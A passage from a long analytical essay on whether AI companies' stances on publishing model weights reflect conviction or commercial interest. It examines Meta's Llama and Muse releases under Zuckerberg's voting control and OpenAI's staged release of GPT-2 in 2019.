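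Neither group could have been protecting subscription income or promoting a cloud service, so belief in open research is the simplest explanation. Contrary Research, a venture investor's research arm, puts EleutherAI on the side of openness, but adds that many vocal supporters of open source have used it for their own gain.

Money can still influence which non-profits get to build models. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, supplied the machines for GPT-NeoX-20B. In 2025 Nvidia promised the Allen Institute $77 million in support for open models. LeCun listed IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the participants in Project Tapestry, a plan by the non-profit AI Alliance to train a shared open model. These companies gain when more people run AI on their own machines. Researchers who sincerely favour openness can have bigger budgets than equally sincere people who favour caution,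 because openness is good for chip sales.

A non-profit can also find it harder than a company to change its mind. A company that withholds a model can still sell access to it, but an organisation that exists to publish models has nothing to offer its supporters if it withholds one, and its staff joined because they believe in publishing. This has mattered little so far because the best-known non-profit models have been weaker than the leading commercial ones. Individuals do change their minds, as Connor Leahy did when he co-founded EleutherAI and later became a prominent campaigner for strict limits on advanced AI.

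### Does the belief survive a change of business?

A useful test of whether a belief depends on an interest is to see whether the belief changes when the interest does. An outsider can compare what someone said about openness while it served their interests with what they said once it no longer did. The comparison also has to account for what else changed over that time. A person who supported open models in 2023 and opposes them now may have reacted to the models' new abilities, which would be to their credit. A change of opinion is more suspicious when it follows a change in the company's fortunes and no new evidence about risk has appeared.

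LeCun has been fairly consistent in supporting openness, even when it stopped suiting his employer. In 2023 his views suited Meta, which was then publishing its main models. Meta later moved towards closed products, and The Decoder describes a widening divide between that strategy and his commitment to open research. He said at the UN that he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in a jointly trained open model, but "that didn't quite fly". He left to found a company, AMI, and kept making the same argument.

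His new business is a weak test of that belief, though, because AMI is working on a different kind of AI and loses nothing when language models are free. According to VKTR, AMI promises to publish its findings and much of its code, but that doesn't necessarily include its model weights. A better test will come if AMI builds something that people would pay for.

According to a record of a May meeting, Liang described when openness would cost him money. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record, though The Low Down, which translated part of it, notes that Liang hasn't. He said DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he put at roughly a sixfold profit. Other firms that host its models have higher costs and can't make money at that price. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold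 profit, a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it, and openness would hurt DeepSeek. Openness therefore means giving up profits that Liang says he doesn't want.

DeepSeek's business changed in 2026, when it took outside investment after refusing it for years. Liang told the new investors that its best models would probably stay open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. This is some evidence of sincerity, but the investors had put little pressure on him yet, and he supplied 40% of the money himself. He also told them that DeepSeek is ultimately a company and has to think about its survival.

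Anthropic's caution about releasing weights hasn't been tested against its commercial interest, because that caution has protected its income for as long as it has sold models. Amodei's concern about safety is older than the company. He co-wrote a widely cited paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, but the paper wasn't about publishing weights.

Anthropic's handling of its old models offers a partial check on its motives. Amodei says harmless open models are a public good, and the first Claude models, from 2023, should qualify because they are much weaker than models anyone can already download. Anthropic has still kept them private. Fear of revealing its methods, or the trouble of preparing a release, explains that better than concern for the public does.

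OpenAI's position changed while its business stayed the same. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open weights. The letter concedes that open weights carry risks, so the two positions aren't strictly contradictory, but such a quick change looks more like tactics than conviction.

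The test can also mislead, because people choose their work partly based on their beliefs. Someone who fears the spread of dangerous models will probably found or join a company that keeps its weights private, and someone who values openness may leave such a company. Their beliefs will then match their financial interests, even though the beliefs came first.

### A convenient belief can be true

The test can't establish whether a belief is true, since someone may hold on to a mistake at great personal sacrifice, and a belief that fails may still be right. Even if Sacks were correct about Anthropic's motives, it wouldn't follow that vaccines can be produced as quickly as viruses. Nvidia's profits likewise aren't evidence about whether defenders need open models, as Hugging Face did in July.

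Motive matters more when people have to take a claim on trust. A virologist can check Amodei's reasoning about pandemics without trusting him. When a developer reports that its private tests found no serious danger, outsiders can't check the work in the same way, so they have good reason to ask what the developer wanted to find.

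## What do Meta's releases show about founder control?

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta published the weights of its main models. In April 2026 it kept a new model's weights private, and by October it was publishing models again, though not its best. Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to make each of these decisions himself, and he has explained many of them in public letters and on calls with investors. Outsiders can therefore compare what he said about openness with what Meta stood to gain at the time.

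### Zuckerberg's majority

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026. That gave him 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or 60.8%, although he held about 13.5% of all shares. The largest outside shareholder in the filing, the investment firm BlackRock, had 2.8% of the votes.

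With this majority, Zuckerberg can elect the directors and defeat any shareholder proposal. The board argues that the arrangement lets it and the managers focus on the long term. Most other shareholders seem to disagree. At the annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to end the two-class structure got 26.5% of the votes. The newsletter writer corpgov calculates in *Meta AGM Results* that it would have got 85.2% without Zuckerberg's votes.

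The table lists the main decisions about weights that Meta has made under this structure.

| Date | Model | Weights | Main commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, until a leak | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users |
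| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published | The same, and no licence for people or companies based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld | |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published | None |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Withheld | |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published | Separate agreement for companies that sell access and earn over $20 million a year |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | Withheld | |

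### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train such models, and that deciding on each request individually would help prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness.

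When LLaMA leaked, Meta wasn't selling access to AI models. It was recovering from its first annual fall in revenue and cutting about 21,000 jobs. The leak turned out to serve Meta's interests. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops. A Google engineer wrote in an internal memo, which leaked in May, that Meta was the clear winner because outsiders were now improving its model for free.

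Zuckerberg had given investors a similar explanation on an earnings call in April. He said that Meta, unlike some competitors, didn't sell cloud computing and had no need to keep its software to itself. Meta would do better if the whole industry adopted its tools, he said, because it could use other people's improvements to lower its costs.

### Llama 2 and the companies that resold it

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed commercial use. Zuckerberg's stated reasons were that more developers could build with an open model and more people could find and fix its flaws. Meta still had no comparable product to sell, and OpenAI and Google were well ahead of it.

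Two terms in Llama 2's licence protected Meta from competitors. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission to use it, which affected only a handful of very large companies. The licence also barred everyone from using the model's outputs to improve another language model. Other developers copied the user limit but set it lower. Alibaba set its limit at 100 million users for one of its Qwen models, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that compared the licences.

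Eight days after the release, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta should get part of the revenue when companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google resold Llama. He didn't expect this to bring in much money soon. Court papers from a group of authors' copyright case against Meta, unsealed in 2025, confirmed that some hosts shared their revenue with the company.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller account of his reasons on the February 2024 earnings call. He said that outside programmers made the models safer and cheaper to run, that a model that became an industry standard was easier to combine with other people's inventions, and that openness helped Meta hire. He thought releasing the models did Meta little harm, because turning a model into a product still takes a lot of work and competitors would have other open models anyway.

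### "Open Source AI is the Path Forward"

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg described two situations in which he might stop releasing model weights. The first was a change in what models could do that made release irresponsible. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) also mentions this caveat. The second was the model itself becoming more of the product. Publishing it would then be a trickier economic decision, he said, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think Meta had reached that point.

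Three months later, on 23 July, Meta published Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion weights, took more than 16,000 Nvidia chips to train, and came close to the best closed models on many tests. Zuckerberg's accompanying letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", remains his most detailed case for releasing weights.

He began with the early years of computing, when companies sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system. The free alternative, Linux, later overtook them. He expected AI to develop the same way, because developers would want models they could adapt and run privately, without depending on a supplier that could change the terms.

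Zuckerberg spoke openly about how releasing Llama would benefit Meta. Apple's control of the iPhone had restricted and taxed Meta's apps for years, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor again in AI. An open model would reach more developers and might become the standard. Meta would lose little, because competitors would soon match any single model and because Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't rely on selling access for its revenue. As Nolan quotes him, releasing Llama didn't "undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Later that month, at a computer graphics conference, he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that Meta wasn't doing this out of altruism and expected wider use of the model to improve its own products.

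Zuckerberg's public arguments in the letter were about power and safety. He wrote that openness would prevent a few companies from controlling AI, and that if everyone had similar models, large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller criminals in check. He also argued that secrecy wouldn't keep American models from China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a small drive. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a theft gives the weights to one government, which has reasons not to share them, while a release gives them to everyone.

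With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using outputs to train other models but kept the limit of 700 million users. In September 2024 it refused to license the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images to people and companies based in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Those versions were no more dangerous in Europe than elsewhere, so the reason for the restriction was Meta's legal exposure. In November Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use.

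### Llama 4 and a more cautious note

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, Zuckerberg said the goal was to build the world's leading AI, open source it and make it available to everyone. Many developers found the models disappointing. Meta had also advertised a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but had earned it with an unpublished version tuned for conversation. It postponed Behemoth, a much larger model announced alongside Llama 4.

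Meta then started again in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Superintelligence" is the industry's word for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a short note that he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of new safety concerns. On an earnings call that day he said that his thinking hadn't really changed, since Meta had always published some models and kept others private. He also raised a commercial concern, wondering whether publishing models so big that few people could use them would mainly help competitors.

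Most people couldn't run the largest Llama 3.1 on their own machines either, and Zuckerberg had celebrated its release a year earlier. He also published a model twice that size in October 2026. Size alone therefore doesn't explain his doubts. Worry about competitors or safety might, but he gave both reasons together and didn't say how much each counted.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had met with a "middling reaction". Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its technology from scratch. *Life After Llama* reports that the model did well on some medical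 and visual tests but fell short in coding and multi-step tasks.

By then Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips, had risen from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, more than a third of the $201 billion in revenue it reported for that year. At the annual meeting, Zuckerberg described four ways to earn the money back: better apps and advertising, personal AI agents, agents for businesses, and AI hardware (Barchart, 2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or writing a program, so two of the four would be products built directly on a model.

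In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At the same time, Meta introduced the Meta Model API, through which other companies could build on the closed model. This put Meta in a business that Zuckerberg's 2024 letter had said it wasn't in.

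### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg returned to openness on 10 August 2026 with a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, whose central idea is that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they could all repair their systems. He also argues that defenders would get more out of the same models than criminals because they would have more computing power.

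He is less sure about biology. He writes that history gives little guidance about the risk, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. That might work for a closed model, but Meta couldn't recall published weights.

The essay's main argument also leaves open whether Meta should publish weights at all. People could use a superintelligent lawyer through a free app that runs on Meta's computers, and Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. He argues separately that open models prevent centralisation and help defenders find flaws, but he promises only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new division is "up and running". That wording suggests Meta had stopped because it was busy rebuilding, rather than because its models had become too dangerous to publish.

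In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Constellation Research suspects that Zuckerberg mainly wanted to join the AI leaders who publish long essays about humanity. The model that Meta released that day was a more concrete commitment. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, from its larger Muse models and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). This standard software licence allows individuals and companies of any size to use, change or sell the model.

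The release had drawbacks for Meta. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that one tier of the Meta Model API exists to collect users' requests and the model's replies as training data, and that Meta gets no such data from downloaded copies. Competitors can also train their own models on Glimmer's outputs. But the release could win over businesses that won't build a product on a licence with conditions, and developers who had become sceptical about what Meta meant by "open".

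### The version that Meta opened in October

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its personal agent or its coding tool. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* says subscriptions could become a lucrative new source of revenue. Meta's shares rose about 4% on the afternoon of the launch.

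Meta released Muse Spark Open three days later. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it quick enough to run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wants everyone to have access to the best models, and that this one met its own safety thresholds after extra training. But Meta had published version 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) states. Version 1.3 had already been on sale for six weeks, and Wonder was better still.

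In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". That helps explain why giving away its previous model costs Meta little, since it can still charge for the current one.

The licence gives Meta further protection. Any business that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over the past year must sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot has the same threshold for Kimi K3, while DeepSeek lets even the largest cloud companies host its models freely. Financial Express' interpretation is that Meta's term is meant to stop cloud competitors from profiting from its research. The new threshold affects far more companies than the old limit of 700 million users, but only those that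 sell access, so a large bank can now use the model internally without asking.

Meta announced its next and smallest model, Muse Ember, on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists access to Ember through the company's own interface at $0.10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $0.50 per million of output, but doesn't offer the weights. Google and Oracle also sell access to Ember, Spark and Wonder through their clouds, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

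### Did business or belief decide?

One reading of this history is that Meta released its weights whenever doing so helped its business. The best evidence is Zuckerberg's statement to Patel in April 2024 that the decision would become harder if the model turned into the product. Two years later, as Meta prepared to sell agents and access, it kept its new model closed. Zuckerberg described this condition before it arose, so critics didn't invent it afterwards. The licence terms also fit this reading. The $20 million threshold does nothing for safety, because a criminal wouldn't ask Meta for permission to host a model, but it does stop other hosts from undercutting Meta's prices.

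This reading doesn't fit the first LLaMA well. If Meta had already seen the advantages of free labour and a common standard, it had no reason to restrict the weights to researchers and then try to remove copies from the internet. Nor does the reading easily explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark when it was behind in coding, since being behind usually favours release. Meta's plans for paid agents may account for that, but an explanation that fits release and secrecy equally well isn't worth much unless it can be used to predict which will happen.

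The other reading is that Zuckerberg has consistently believed in openness and applied that belief case by case. His main argument in both 2024 and 2026 was that wide access prevents a few companies from holding too much power, and that well-equipped defenders can contain criminals who have the same models. He had also warned since 2024 that he might not publish everything, so withholding some models didn't break a promise. Muse Glimmer's unconditional licence is easier to explain if he cares about openness for its own sake, though releasing a small model was also a way to regain developers' trust without giving up much.

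But changes in risk don't explain the order of the Muse releases well. If the original Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, publishing its improved successor in October should have been harder to justify. Meta could reply that extra safety training had made the successor safer, or that the release of Kimi K3 in July had reduced the additional risk of publishing it. However, the Kimi K3 release is also consistent with a commercial motive, because it made withholding weights less profitable for Meta, as earlier releases had for Mistral.

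Muse Ember is the hardest model to reconcile with the second reading. Meta had just judged a much larger model safe for anyone to download, so safety is an unlikely reason for withholding its smallest one. Cost isn't the reason either, because Ember is cheap to run. But Meta designed Ember for simple tasks that businesses repeat in enormous numbers and will pay for. Meta also used Muse Wonder Full to help train Ember, so publishing Ember's weights could help competitors learn from Wonder Full. Meta may still release Ember later.

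Zuckerberg's statements about danger also changed in an odd way. In July 2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed, he stressed caution about what to publish. In August 2026, when models were far more capable, he warned instead that restricting them would lead to centralisation. Someone mainly concerned about risk would more naturally have become more careful over that year. He may have changed his mind about where the danger lies, but the essay doesn't mention new evidence that would explain it.

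Each reading may explain part of Meta's behavior. Zuckerberg's belief in openness probably helps explain why Meta keeps returning to open releases when it could sell every model it makes. But that belief is too general to determine which model to publish, when, or on what terms. Meta's choices on those questions since April 2026 have mostly followed its commercial interest.

### What the majority of votes changes

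Founder control lets Zuckerberg act on a conviction without anyone's agreement, while other shareholders bear most of any loss. If a release lowered Meta's value by $1 billion, his shares would lose about $135 million and everyone else's about $865 million. He can also disregard investors who dislike the expense. In April 2024 Meta's shares fell about 10% in a day after he announced higher spending on AI, and three months later he released the largest Llama model for free. If shareholders could have dismissed him, he might have had to charge for it.

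The same freedom allowed him to reverse course. Companies that had built products on Llama after reading the 2024 letter could keep the weights they had, but neither they nor Meta's shareholders could make Meta publish a successor.

Outside shareholders would not necessarily have protected the public better. They mostly want Meta to earn more, and a profitable release can still be dangerous. At the 2026 meeting, a proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data in AI received 10.2% of the votes. Corpgov calculates that without Zuckerberg's votes it would have received only 32.9%, and a proposal on data protection and chatbots would have received 21.3%. None of the ten shareholder proposals dealt with the release of weights.

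OpenAI also follows Meta's present pattern, publishing gpt-oss while selling access to stronger models, even though no founder has a majority of its votes. Founder control therefore probably explains less about which models Meta publishes than Meta's business does. It matters more for how suddenly Meta can change its policy and how few people have to agree. Zuckerberg wrote in August that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria for releases, though his votes still decide who those directors are.

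## Was OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 restraint or publicity?

In February 2019, OpenAI refused to publish the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people could use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI was not selling access to its models then, whereas Meta began keeping its newest weights private around the time it started selling access to its own. Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention, which would have been useful because it was about to set up a company that could take outside investment. It released the full model nine months later.

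### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the largest version could continue for a page in mostly coherent English. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI expected that some other researchers could reproduce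 the model, but hoped that withholding it would initially limit how many did and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for building detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the delay and a template agreement for sharing models |
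| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Early accounts say the two smallest versions of GPT-2 have 117 million and 345 million weights. Those figures were counting errors, according to the model's documentation, which is copied in RepoMind's *gpt-2*.

OpenAI may not have planned these stages from the start. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In an update that May, it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions over time and study the effects of each.

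### Nine months of research

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the delay. Nine of the paper's fifteen authors worked at OpenAI. The company gave four outside groups access to the unreleased versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's text after fine-tuning.

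In Cornell's early work, a person picked the most readable samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain then repeated the test without anyone selecting the samples. Each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 produced 300 news stories from the opening sentence of a Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of ten.

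The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. Readers often excused factual mistakes if the story seemed plausible. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody said they suspected a machine had written what they read.

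OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model, but it had already accepted the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, in August. In a staged release, each published version becomes the baseline for the next, so several small steps can add up to a large one without any of them looking risky.

The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI's simplest detector correctly classified 88% of samples when the machine text came from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% when it came from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95%, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. It had estimated in August that a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500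 machine posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and each model produced propaganda fairly consistent with the ideology it was trained on, which showed that misuse was possible. To see whether anyone was attempting it, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Its staff found people discussing GPT-2 but no sign that they were building anything, and most seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could have missed governments and sophisticated criminals. They also attributed the forum discussions to the media attention in February. If they were right, the announcement had interested some of the people OpenAI meant to keep the model from.

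OpenAI doesn't seem to have based its release timetable on these findings. In August it wrote that the credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

OpenAI also chose its partners, set the terms of their access and made the final decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

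### The case against OpenAI

Most academics who worked on language technology reacted badly to the announcement, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract coverage.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. She called its conduct the opposite of open and objected that it prevented other scientists from reproducing the work. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which hadn't destroyed society even though anyone could use it to fake a picture. People had learned to distrust pictures because they knew about Photoshop, so by this argument releasing GPT-2 would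 help protect them from fake text.

In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote that he thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage, because the big news stories appeared at the same moment as the company's post. He also wrote that OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work to the press by emphasising human safety. The Next Web confirmed that OpenAI had sent details to selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time, but described this as ordinary practice.

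Lipton had considered technology like GPT-2 a risk since 2015, when he trained a model that could fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. He thought the OpenAI staff might well have been alarmed by what they saw. But he objected that withholding GPT-2 achieved nothing, because it was a normal next step that any of dozens of strong labs might take within a month or two.

That argument weakens Anandkumar's complaint about reproducibility. If dozens of labs could soon build their own GPT-2, the delay did them little harm. It mattered more to researchers without access to large computers, who were also least able to check OpenAI's claims.

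The press made the danger sound worse than OpenAI had. The February announcement mentioned "concerns about malicious applications", but Wired called the model too dangerous to make public and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. In November, The Next Web's headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) repeated a phrase that OpenAI hadn't used in its announcement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called such headlines "overwrought".

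OpenAI still overestimated how soon the harm would come. In a 2024 essay that revisits the decision, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compares forecasters of AI risk to financial traders, who can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's defenders thought the habit of considering how people might misuse a model before releasing it mattered more than GPT-2 itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the open letter, argues that AI research can't progress sustainably unless developers do this. It calls Photoshop a poor comparison because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

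OpenAI pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated how to publish dangerous findings. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they disclose it publicly. AI researchers had no such custom. They could practise one on GPT-2, which probably wasn't truly dangerous, in case they later needed it for a model that was.

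Other groups were similarly cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover, a news-writing model, in stages. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some people still recommended staged release four years after GPT-2. Staged release also depends on keeping the withheld weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

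### Two attempts to copy the model

In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, tried to reproduce the full GPT-2. He trained his copy for about a week on Google's specialised chips, which he used free through a research programme, and announced that he would publish it.

Leahy's copy was much weaker than the original. According to his *Addendum*, it scored 109 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while GPT-2 scored 8.6. The score measures uncertainty, so lower is better, and 109 is equivalent to a choice among 109 equally likely words. Leahy had used at least as much computing power as OpenAI but got some of the settings wrong.

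Leahy decided not to publish after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. He thought that his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, but that releasing it could help someone build a stronger one and would undermine a norm that the field might later need.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, adapted Grover's code, trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 and published it in August, days after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues say they wanted others to be able to build on the model. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* notes that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at list prices, but Google supplied it free.

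AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown students' replication of GPT-2 as proof that a skilled bad actor could have replicated it too. The students' copy of the training data has outlasted their model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were downloading the data almost 500,000 times a month.

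Lipton was right that many groups could replicate GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so. But nobody published a full-size copy for six months, partly because some groups that could have chose to wait. So the delay probably kept the full model from people who couldn't train one themselves.

The delay achieved much less after August. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because determined people could replicate the model. Other developers had published larger models by November. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

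### The money, and an email from 2016

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015. On 2 January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk and the other leaders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build something dangerous. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

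OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit. It partly supports OpenAI's account of GPT-2, because Sutskever had a safety argument for secrecy three years before the company had a model worth withholding. It also shows that OpenAI's early openness was partly self-interested, because it helped the company recruit, while the public had heard only about the benefits to humanity.

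More documents became public in January 2026 as the case approached trial. In private notes from November 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worried that a promise to remain a non-profit would turn out to be a lie if OpenAI changed its structure a few months later. The notes concern the company's structure rather than its model weights, but they show that OpenAI's leaders were considering a for-profit business more than a year before GPT-2.

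On 11 March 2019, 25 days after the GPT-2 headlines, OpenAI announced a new company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit that controlled it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said it would license some of its technology to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe Microsoft as OpenAI's largest investor and at first its only supplier of cloud computing.

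GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion weights. OpenAI never published them. In June it began offering access through a paid service, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself. OpenAI explained that the income would pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. The ability to cut off customers was a better safety measure than anything OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, and it also suited the company's commercial interests.

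### Checking the explanations against the record

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | OpenAI studies misuse before releasing larger versions | It did, with four outside partners |
| Restraint | Worrying results slow the release | OpenAI called itself more cautious in August but released the next version anyway |
| Publicity | OpenAI draws the press's attention to the danger | It briefed journalists in advance, and their headlines went further than it had |
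| Publicity | OpenAI loses interest once the headlines fade | It continued the research for nine months |
| Publicity | OpenAI repeats the tactic with its next model | It published the GPT-3 paper quietly |
| Preparing to sell | OpenAI keeps the weights for a paid product | It gave GPT-2 away but kept GPT-3 |

Publicity explains the February launch well but not the months that followed. OpenAI negotiated legal agreements with four universities and institutes, which a company that wanted only headlines had no need to do. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis* that OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or media campaign, although GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2. By then OpenAI had Microsoft's money and perhaps less need of attention, so the quiet release counts only moderately against the critics.

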